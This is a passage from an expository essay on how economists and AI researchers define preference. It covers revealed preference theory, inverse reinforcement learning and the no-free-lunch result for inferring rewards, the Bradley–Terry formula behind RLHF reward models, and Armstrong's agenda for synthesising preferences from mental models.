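A high score isn't proof of good judgement either. Someone who always puts all her points into the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, since her choices fit a utility function that depends only on that account. But when points cost more in the left-hand account, she could have had a larger prize at the same 50% chance by choosing the right. The generalised axiom allows her to value the left-hand account for its own sake, and we think she is making a mistake because we assume that she wants the money.

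### Behavioural and mental readings

Samuelson's successors disagree about what his theory establishes. Dietrich and List distinguish the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. Somebody can accept the first claim and reject the second, as archaeologists do when they use pots as evidence of how people lived. The word "revealed" suggests this position, since it implies that a choice reveals something else. Dietrich and List reject both claims, and point out that the range of evidence in a science usually grows over time.

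Their positive argument is that we should believe in whatever must exist for our best scientific theories to be true, unless we have reasons to doubt the theories themselves. Physicists accept electrons on these grounds. The best economic theories contain rankings and utility functions that play the role of preferences, and they argue that playing this role is a good sign of a mental state. So economists should accept that people really have preferences, although the theories may simplify them.

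The weak step is the inference from the theory to the mind. Ada's utility function, the smaller of c + 2t − 8 and 2c + t − 6, summarises her shopping, but it is hardly a discovery about her. Dietrich and List give a better reason to distinguish preferences from patterns of choice in their version of the apple case. A guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but when offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small. He may dislike being greedy, or he may only want his hosts to think well of him. Both explanations fit his choices so far, but which one is right would affect how he described his reasons if we asked, and might affect what he did alone in the kitchen. If preferences were only the pattern in the choices we have seen, it would be pointless to ask which explanation is right.

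Hausman's main argument is that we can infer what a person prefers from what she chooses only if we know what she thinks her options are. He concludes that preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. Game theory also requires people to rank outcomes that they can't choose between, because another player's move will decide which one happens.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts the point about belief but argues that economists should include people's beliefs in their account of the options, and can then still define preference as choice. Beck quotes her two rules for describing an option. The description must agree with what the person believes about the option. It must also include any feature they perceive that affects their choices, so that they would choose differently if they thought it was absent. By these rules, the man with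 the petrol was choosing gin, and the guest was choosing whether to take the last apple.

Beck objects that a feature affects someone's choices only because it matters to her, so an economist who follows the second rule would be using information about her motives without calling it that. This doesn't seem to follow. We can find out that people are less likely to take an apple when only one is left, even if we don't know whether they are polite, shy or superstitious, and Thoma wants to let economists leave such motives unknown. Thoma's rule has a different problem, which is that adding every feature that changes a person's choices to the description of the options also removes the evidence of inconsistency. The guest passes the test, but so might Ben and the students whose prices for gambles conflicted with their choices.

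Thoma's strongest reason for defining preference by choice is that economists can then leave the causes of choice to psychologists. The economists' theories apply equally to people who calculate, people who follow habits and people who copy their neighbours. Beck replies that we can keep this advantage and still treat preferences as mental states, if we define a mental state by what it does rather than by how it works inside. On this view, which philosophers call functionalism, any process that ranks the options and guides choice in the right way counts as a preference.

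Critics also object that if "she prefers coffee" means that she chooses coffee, it can't explain why she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends the view that explanations work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. In this sense, one preference ranking can explain a year of purchases even if it caused none of them.

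An example that Beck adapts from Thoma shows the limits of this answer. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before important meetings, because tea is better for her nerves. If we observed her for a month without an important meeting, the pattern "coffee over tea" would fit everything we saw, but it would lead us to predict the wrong drink for the first morning with one. To know how far a pattern extends, we need some idea of what produces it.

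The mental reading is therefore closer to the informal concept, although the behavioural one is good enough for forecasting sales when next month will be much like this one. Most economists seem to take a position between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have largely not followed Samuelson in eliminating mental states, and he may have changed his mind.

### Counting only the choices that never reverse

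In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way for economists to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. They accept that choices can depend on what they call *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of a list or which option applies if the person does nothing. They count only *unambiguous* choices. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

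Suppose an employee joins a pension scheme when her employer enrols her automatically, but stays out when she has to fill in a form to join. Her choices conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel draw no conclusion about which is better for her. But if she always picks a scheme with an employer contribution over the same scheme without one, they conclude that the scheme with the contribution is better for her. Their approach also doesn't rank the safe gamble against the long shot for the students, although the students would surely take either over simply losing a dollar.

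The resulting relation can never form a cycle, and the stamp collector's choices show why. In pairs, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three comparisons were unambiguous, she could choose none of the stamps when a dealer offered her all three at once. But she has to choose something, say A. She has now chosen A when C was available, so her choice of C over A is no longer unambiguous. Her choices of A over B and B over C remain unambiguous, but she doesn't unambiguously choose A over C, so the relation isn't transitive. An economist can still use it to rule out B and C when all three are on offer.

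This definition leaves many pairs of options unranked. The more the way of asking affects people's choices, the fewer pairs can be ranked, and in the extreme case an economist could recommend almost anything. But the definition has the advantage of not requiring economists to assume that one way of asking reveals the real preference.

Before applying the method, somebody must also decide what counts as an ancillary condition, which is Broome's question again. If the number of apples in the bowl is an ancillary condition, the guest has no preference about taking an apple, but if it is part of what she chooses, her choices are consistent.

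Mistakes require a similar decision. The man with the petrol drinks it when he thinks it is gin and refuses it when he can read the label, so his choices alone don't determine whether petrol is good for him. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The visitors clearly don't prefer being hit by a car, but the evidence for discarding their choice concerns what they noticed and believed. Other economists and AI researchers go further and include a model of the person's errors in the definition itself.

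A consistent error is harder to detect. If the smoker lights up in every situation tested, smoking counts as his unambiguous choice, however much he regrets it. A rule for sorting choices also can't help the paralysed patient, who has made none.

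## Inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour

When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, nobody concludes that she wanted to lose it. We explain the move by her wish to win and her failure to notice a threat. AI researchers have turned this kind of explanation into a definition of preference. They represent what a person wants with a reward function, and the way she turns it into behaviour, errors included, with a rule they call a *planner*:

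A person prefers A to B if and only if A has a higher total reward than B under the reward function that, combined with her planner, best explains her behaviour.

This definition allows a choice to conflict with a preference, as our similarity conditions require. An economist no longer has to discard the choice of the American who steps into a British road, because she can attribute it to a planner that includes the American's expectation that traffic comes from the left. But she observes only the behaviour, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

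### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The programmer has to supply the reward function, which is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the reverse problem of finding someone's reward function from their observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

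Economists have worked on much the same problem, and the preferences they infer have proved useful for prediction. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and explain why a reward function can be more useful than a record of behaviour. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past sales reveal little about what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

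However, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest gives everything a reward of zero, so whatever a person does is optimal because nothing else would have earned her more. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but they fit the data perfectly.

We can't exclude the zero reward as a mistake, because some people really are indifferent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an indifferent person may do anything, including exactly what someone with a strong preference would do. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some people who do have preferences. Amin and Singh require a correct answer only for people who have some preference.

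Ng and Russell's own remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For a commuter who always takes the train, the zero reward gives a margin of zero, so any function that ranks the train above the bus does better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this idea to groups of people who all make mistakes. It selects the reward function that puts their average behaviour furthest ahead of some other behaviour that the researcher knows, or assumes, to be much worse. This assumption is a judgement about what people prefer that doesn't come from watching them, though it is often safe, for example if the other behaviour is driving into walls.

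### Three explanations of a cup of tea

People also make mistakes that follow a pattern. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. If we assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips, we will mistake their repeated errors for preferences. To avoid this, we also have to infer the planner, which is the process that turns their preferences into choices.

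Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we can infer little about a person's preferences from her behaviour if we don't know her planner. They define a planner as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

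Consider the visitor who always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Habit: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither |

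Watching her for longer doesn't help. Suppose she drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. The rational planner still fits if we give a reward of 1 to whatever she drinks at each time of day and 0 to the alternative. The anti-rational planner fits if we reverse the signs of those rewards, and a habit planner fits if we build her timetable into it. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation would add no information.

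They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, using a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward function is. A person's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. They call this a *no-free-lunch* result, after theorems showing that no method of learning works without assumptions.

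The result matters to anyone who has to act for her. Suppose a robot must serve her a drink, and we know only that her reward function is one of the first two in the table. Whether it serves tea or coffee, it may give her the worse drink. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average under either reward function, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

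### Why simplicity doesn't help

The anti-rational visitor, who wants coffee and unfailingly picks the wrong drink, sounds like a contrived explanation. Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Their argument that it can't select the right pair goes as follows:

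1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's policy. By applying its planner to its reward function, a program can compute her policy.
2. From her policy, a few more lines of code produce the habit planner, and one more line produces a reward of zero.
3. The habit pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant c. The same holds for the rational planner that gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and for its anti-rational counterpart.
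4. A realistic pair also has to describe her biases in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what she pays for chocolate more than what she pays for wine. It is therefore probably much longer.

Another argument works without step 4. If a planner p and a reward function R fit her behaviour, then so do the opposite planner and −R, and reversing both takes very little code. So even if the realistic pair were the simplest, a pair that reverses all her preferences would be almost as simple.

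The choice between R and −R matters even though both predict the same behaviour, because a robot that attributes R to the visitor serves her tea, while one that attributes −R to her serves coffee. By contrast, when rival theories in physics make identical predictions, physicists can use either one, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the same result, points out.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the operations in steps 1 and 2 are short. In a language designed to abbreviate the realistic pair to a single character, that pair would be the simplest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though these operations are short in ordinary ones. The argument also assumes that any function can be a planner, however unlike a human mind. Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that people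 disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that thousands of years of work on rationality have produced no simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves a habit pair among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each of the three pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would probably still admit other bad pairs that divide the complexity differently. There is also no independent reason to think that people's planners and reward functions are equally complex.

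NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, published its reviewers' reports on a draft of the paper. One reviewer thought the assumption behind step 4 was strong and lacked justification, and that the results would mean little if the constant was large. The reviewer found the reply about the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the no-free-lunch result added little to Everitt's and the argument about simplicity was the paper's real contribution. Another objected that the paper contained no human data, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward.

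That last objection is reasonable if we only want a robot to copy a skilled driver, because a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the robot drives well. But the objection doesn't solve the problem for the definition of preference, because under that definition, whether the visitor prefers tea depends on which pair is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that we can't derive from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since "the visitor prefers tea" is a claim about her mind rather than about what anybody ought to do. The theorem concerns behaviour, so other evidence about her mind might still help.

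They give an example of such evidence in an appendix. Alice has a strong hand at poker, and her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though they assign her opposite rewards. We could tell them apart by inspecting the procedure she used to decide, provided we knew what its parts stood for. Armstrong later tried to find preferences in people's mental models instead of in their behaviour.

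Others have looked for assumptions that are modest enough to accept. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the rewards, and training a program to infer the reward from the behaviour. For example, if we know that people in a maze want to reach the exit, we can see which turns are mistakes. This is promising if people make similar mistakes when they choose a career, but we can't learn whether they do by watching them in the maze.

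*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead considers all the reward functions that fit the data and selects one that limits the worst possible error. This is sensible if those functions mostly agree. But if they include both R and −R, the safest compromise is roughly to treat the person as indifferent, which doesn't help someone who has a preference.

### The formula behind many chatbots

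Many companies that train chatbots rely on an assumption about the planner. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To get from comparisons to scores, they commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A is:

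P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here e is about 2.718. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11 and 10 give the same result.

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Programmers use the formula in reverse to estimate scores from choices. If people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 1 point apart. The formula also makes predictions that can be wrong. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A's score is about 2 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time.

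This implicitly defines preference. Someone prefers A to B if she is more likely to choose A than B, and the strength of her preference is how much more likely she is to choose A. The definition is exact, simple and easy to apply to millions of comparisons, but it differs from the informal concept in several ways.

The formula always predicts transitive preferences, because its scores put the answers in order. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73% of the time. The best the formula can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair, which hides the cycle. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, programmers can avoid this by training a program that takes in two options and predicts which one a person will choose, without scoring either. This program can represent cycles, but it needs a lot of data to learn transitivity where it does hold.

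The formula also uses the gap between two scores to represent both how strongly someone prefers an answer and how reliably she chooses it. If a woman always picks tea but wouldn't mind coffee, the formula puts an infinite gap between the two. A man who agonises over two job offers may have a nearly 50% chance of choosing either, which makes the gap close to zero even though he cares very much which one he takes.

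A preference belongs to one person, but companies usually combine comparisons from many people. If 73% of comparisons favour A over B, it could be that everyone is a little unsure, or that 73 out of 100 people firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. Nathan Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people's preferences can shift during a long series of comparisons and are influenced by how the options appear on the screen. In his view, a reward model at best compresses many different considerations into one number.

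A person's choice of B in the remaining 27% of cases can be interpreted in two ways. The formula can be derived by assuming that she adds a random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and picks the higher total. According to Rawat and Rust, economists interpret these amounts as real influences on her preference that the observer can't see, such as wanting a shorter answer because she is in a hurry. On this view she always chooses what she prefers at that moment. Many AI researchers treat the same variation as error, so that she chooses against her preference 27% of the time. Both views imply the same choices, so comparisons alone can't show whether a chatbot that always gives her A is correcting her mistakes or ignoring her reasons.

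### Comparing paths by reward or by regret

When people compare courses of action, such as two video clips of a robot at work, programmers must choose which number to put in the formula for each one. They have usually added up the rewards in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2022) instead proposed using *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions.

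Suppose a delivery van is ten streets from its destination, and each street it drives costs one point. In one clip it drives three streets towards the destination, and in the other, three streets away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual method predicts that people will be evenly divided. But after the second clip, the van is thirteen streets away, so the whole trip will take sixteen streets instead of ten. That clip's regret is therefore 6, and the first clip's is 0. With regret instead of total reward, the formula predicts that more than 99% of people will choose the first clip, which seems much more realistic.

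Knox and his colleagues tested both definitions on people recruited online. The participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery, gaining or losing points on the way, and then compared pairs of short paths. Regret predicted their answers better than summed reward did. Reward functions inferred from the answers using regret also led to better play. The researchers also proved that unlimited answers from people who judge by regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the original, while summed reward lacks this guarantee in several settings.

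The experiment could test the definitions because the researchers had told the participants what to value, but this also limits what we can learn from it about people who compare paths by their own values. To judge by regret, a person must know the best way to continue, which is easy on a small grid but hard when comparing two pieces of legal advice. The two definitions also formalise different concepts, since summed reward concerns what happened in the clip and regret concerns how good the decisions were. People who say they "prefer" a clip could mean either, so anyone who collects such answers should ask a more specific question.

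### What behaviour can and can't fix

If we knew which planner a person followed, we could learn much more about her rewards from her behaviour, but not everything. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the basic result that behaviour can identify rewards only up to a *potential*, an arbitrary number assigned to each state.

For example, suppose a reward function fits a walker's routes, and we add 5 points whenever she enters the park and subtract 5 whenever she leaves. The total for any walk that begins and ends outside the park stays the same, so the new function predicts the same routes. More generally, predictions don't change if we choose any potential Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where γ is the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Over an indefinitely long course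 of action, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. We therefore can't conclude from a high reward for entering the park that she likes entering parks.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that behaviour can also leave open how reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose a raffle ticket gives an equal chance of an umbrella or a hat, and a woman buys one at a price equivalent to 3 points. The umbrella could be worth 10 points to her and the hat 0, or the umbrella −90 and the hat 100, since the average is 5 in both cases. If she never gets to choose between the prizes, we can't tell from her ticket purchases which one she prefers.

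AI researchers call a person *Boltzmann-rational* if she chooses better options more often, in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour leaves only these two kinds of ambiguity about her reward function. Neither matters while her circumstances stay the same, because all the reward functions that fit her behaviour then rank her possible policies in the same order.

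We can learn more about people's preferences if they sometimes make mistakes than if they never do. If a commuter takes the train every day, we can't tell whether she prefers cycling to the bus. If she sometimes cycles and occasionally takes the bus, and she chooses better options more often, we can infer how she ranks all three. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has a similar result about people who are still learning what to do. If we know only that their average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, we can recover only the action they prefer in each state. We can learn more if we assume they are Boltzmann-rational, but the paper acknowledges that this model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

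The ambiguities become serious when circumstances change. If the raffle's organisers raise the chance of an umbrella to 60%, the ticket is worth 6 points to a woman who values the umbrella at 10 and the hat at 0. If she values them at −90 and 100, it is worth −14. Both reward functions fit all her past purchases, but the first now predicts that she will buy the ticket and the second that she won't. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the probabilities, however small, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour may be as wrong as their measure allows. The same is true if we apply the rewards with a different discount factor. These are worst cases, so a particular method may do better, but fitting the old behaviour perfectly doesn't guarantee that it will.

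One solution is to watch people in several environments. If the woman buys tickets at different odds, we can work out what each prize is worth to her. Skalse and Abate report that Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 how combining observations from different environments reduces the ambiguity. This helps only if we already know the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's three pairs fit her behaviour in every environment.

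### What a wrong planner does to the answer

Nobody has a fully accurate model of how people turn preferences into behaviour, so we need to know how much a wrong model matters. Getting the noise level wrong is harmless. Suppose we divide the gap between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number σ, so that a higher σ means more random choices. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, we infer a gap of 1 when we assume that σ is 1 and a gap of 2 when we assume that it is 2, but A has the higher score either way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred rewards.

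Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates if we want the person's whole ranking of policies. If we only want to know which policy is best for her, she can make any mistakes as long as, in every situation, she sometimes takes each action and takes the best one more often than any other. The assumption that she is perfectly rational tolerates no errors.

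A smoker who chooses to smoke nine times out of ten, but would be better off by his own standards if he stopped, doesn't meet even the weaker condition. The inferred preferences will rank smoking as best for him, and more data will only strengthen that result. The result may show no sign of the error. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the inferred reward remains well defined when the model of behaviour is wrong, but it may not be the person's own.

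Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar danger with advertising. A program shows people manipulative adverts, records that they buy the products, and infers that they like the products. With a separate planner, it could instead infer that the adverts had overridden people's preferences. We couldn't say this if we defined preferences by choice. But the program could also explain the purchases as rational behaviour by people who want the products whenever they have seen the adverts. Which explanation it adopts depends on what its designers assumed.

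### Petrol and cigarettes

The man who drinks petrol is easier to describe with a planner than with choices alone. We can model him with a planner that includes the false belief that the glass contains gin, and a reward function that ranks drinking gin above drinking nothing and drinking nothing above drinking petrol. This model explains why he drinks from the glass, and correctly implies that he doesn't prefer petrol. If we instead assume that he knows what is in the glass, we would infer by the same method that he likes petrol.

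His behaviour can't fully show which assumption is right. If he stops when he smells the petrol, we could still say that he likes petrol as long as he can't smell it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the general problem, and treats an agent's beliefs about the world, like its rewards, as something that behaviour only partly reveals. In practice we would ask the man what he thought he was drinking and believe him, which still requires an assumption, though a good one, about how his words relate to his beliefs.

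Researchers can model the smoker with a planner that gives too much weight to the present. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences while allowing for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. In a common version, a reward of size r that is d days away has a present value of r / (1 + d). Suppose smoking on Tuesday is worth 4 points to him that day, and not smoking on Tuesday is worth 10 points to him on Thursday, when he will feel healthier.

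| Day on which he decides | Value of smoking on Tuesday | Value of not smoking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 / 2 = 2 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | Gives his lighter away |
| Tuesday | 4 / 1 = 4 | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 | Borrows a match and smokes |

A single reward function now explains both days. It assigns a higher reward to not smoking, so the definition implies that he prefers to stop, and his smoking doesn't show that he was insincere on Monday. If he instead discounted future rewards by a fixed percentage per day, he would never change his mind like this.

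But the verdict depends on treating his impatience as part of the planner. Someone else could include it in the reward function and say that he really cares more about today. A third person could say that he prefers smoking and gave the lighter away to please his wife. Ordinary speakers also disagree about what the smoker prefers, so allowing more than one answer doesn't make the definition inadequate. Still, anyone who uses it to judge a tobacco tax should say which answer they assumed.

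We also can't solve the problem by ruling out strange planners in advance. A habit with no reward is a bad explanation of why the visitor drinks tea, but the right one for a blink, and probably for a thermostat. For the paralysed patient, the right planner is one that produces no movement, no matter what he wants. This planner allows him to have a preference between the two treatments, but every reward function fits his behaviour equally well, so the nurse still can't find out which one he prefers.

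## Defining preference by mental states or by reflection

If a visitor's behaviour can't show whether she prefers tea, we can look for the answer in her mind. Economists before Samuelson thought of preferences as mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued in 1934 for dropping cardinal utility from economics, but still assumed that people act with a purpose and that their preferences are mental evaluations.

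Anyone who defines preference by mental states has to say which states count and what happens when they conflict. Stuart Armstrong proposed assembling a person's preferences from small comparisons she makes in her head. Several philosophers and economists have instead appealed to what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly.

### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong published his proposal as a research agenda in 2019, two years after he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences. It starts from what he calls a *partial preference*, which is a comparison a person makes, within a mental model, between situations that differ only along one axis. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would like to take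 a friend to a film. Her mental model contains herself, the film, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the comparison, so we can't derive a general rule for her behaviour from it.

Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a normative assumption. But the assumption gets around his theorem, because two people can behave identically but have different mental models. If the visitor drinks tea out of habit but her mental model ranks coffee higher, she prefers coffee by this definition.

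His first exact version of the idea compared two fixed values of one feature at a time. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* explains that this was too narrow to express even a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

A person uses only a few mental models at any moment, so Armstrong also includes the ones she would form if asked a short hypothetical question. A long question could give her a new preference, and even a short one can influence her answer. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier proposal of Armstrong's, gives the example of someone who has no view about liposuction. He will oppose it if he first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if he first hears that efficient people use it.

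The next step is to find out what each comparison is about. When someone wishes she were rich, some pattern in her brain stands for being rich, and an AI system would have to identify that pattern. Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding problem*. Armstrong suggests looking for patterns in the brain that predict facts outside it, such as how much money she has.

Each partial preference also gets a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong gives less weight to comparisons of extreme situations, because people's concepts may not apply to them. For example, someone may be quite sure how we should treat conscious plants, but a conscious plant might not be a plant in any sense she is used to.

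He then sorts the partial preferences into three main groups:

- Basic preferences about the world, such as wanting somebody to understand black holes.
- Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself.
- Preferences about preferences (meta-preferences), such as wanting to be more generous.

By default, he adds up the preferences about the world, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. He thinks preferences about identity are more fragile, and combines them with a formula that stays close to the lowest score. For someone who wants to be both honest and brave, scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but the formula favours the balanced result because its lowest score is 5 instead of 1. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, and some can change how preferences are combined.

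The result is a single utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is easier to apply in new situations than a collection of fragments, and because he expects it to be more stable. In the interview, he argues that people with inconsistent preferences lose things they value, as the stamp collector loses her money, so they will come under pressure to become consistent.

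The method corrects mistakes about facts but not bad values. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, his utility function will include happiness and respect but not the relationship. If he is a bigot, his utility function will reflect his bigotry.

### A small synthesis

Suppose the smoker makes three comparisons when he thinks about having a cigarette. He also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 3, not to let cravings run his life. This meta-preference subtracts 3 from the weight of the craving.

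| Comparison | Favours | Original weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette would taste good now | Smoking | 6 | 3 |
| His lungs would be healthier without it | Not smoking | 4 | 4 |
| His flat would smell better without it | Not smoking | 1 | 1 |

With the original weights, smoking wins by 6 to 5. After the adjustment, not smoking wins by 5 to 3, so the definition implies that he prefers not to smoke, although the craving still has some weight.

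A meta-preference can reduce a preference's weight to zero but not below. *Resolving human values* explains why with the example of someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. If he decides he shouldn't worry about his body weight, he may stop wanting to be slim, but he won't start wanting to be fat.

Simple addition works less well when there are more than two options. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to the bicycle, the bicycle to the bus, and the train to the bus, each with a weight of 1. Armstrong's original method gave the winner of each comparison half a point and took half a point from the loser. The first two comparisons put the train 1 point above the bus, and the third increases the gap to 2. But the third comparison was already implicit in the other two, so it shouldn't double the gap.

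*Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* replaces addition with a compromise. Each comparison of weight w calls for a gap of w between its two options. The method chooses the utilities that minimise the total of this quantity over all comparisons:

w × (w − actual gap)²

For the commuter, we can set the bicycle at 0, the train at x and the bus at −x. The total is then 2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)², which is smallest when x is ⅔. The gap between train and bus is therefore 4/3, which lies between the 2 that the first two comparisons would give and the 1 that the third would give alone.

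The new rule doesn't change either verdict on the smoker, but it could with other weights. Suppose his craving has a weight of 3 and each of the two comparisons against smoking has a weight of 2. By addition, not smoking wins by 4 to 3. Under the new rule, each comparison in effect counts by the square of its weight, so smoking wins by 9 to 8.

Armstrong hopes such choices won't matter much as long as every version avoids disaster. That may be good enough for designing an AI system, but it is a weakness in a definition of preference, because what the smoker prefers would depend on which rule we picked.

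Armstrong's most complete worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, describes an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The example turns the robot's conflicting preferences about these objects into one utility function, assuming we know what the robot's symbols stand for. Even with that assumption, when a purple cube arrives, we could reasonably extend the robot's preferences to it in several ways, and the three steps of collecting, weighting and combining preferences don't determine which is right.

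### Objections to the agenda

Readers of the agenda raised the same problem for people. The researcher Wei Dai said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this preference to every possible universe, because he couldn't tell which physical systems have such experiences. He called this a very hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't solve it yet, and replied that it belonged to the symbol grounding step. That is the right step for the problem, but his reply doesn't solve it, and every later step depends on a solution.

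Wei Dai also worried that many people have bad meta-preferences. If there is one true morality, a method that relies on them could permanently lock in the wrong values. Armstrong answered that he would defer to a moral theory if given compelling reasons for it, but thought this unlikely. The worry is serious for anyone who plans to let an AI system act on the result, but it matters less for the definition, since people can prefer things that are morally wrong.

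*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* objects that too many parts of the method are designed by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then got better results from larger models that learned their own. The post argues that people are unreliable when they reason about their own reasoning, so an AI system that followed their meta-preferences might do something disastrous. It adds that much of the difficulty is probably hidden in the first step, because a program must already be good at interpreting people to extract a partial preference.

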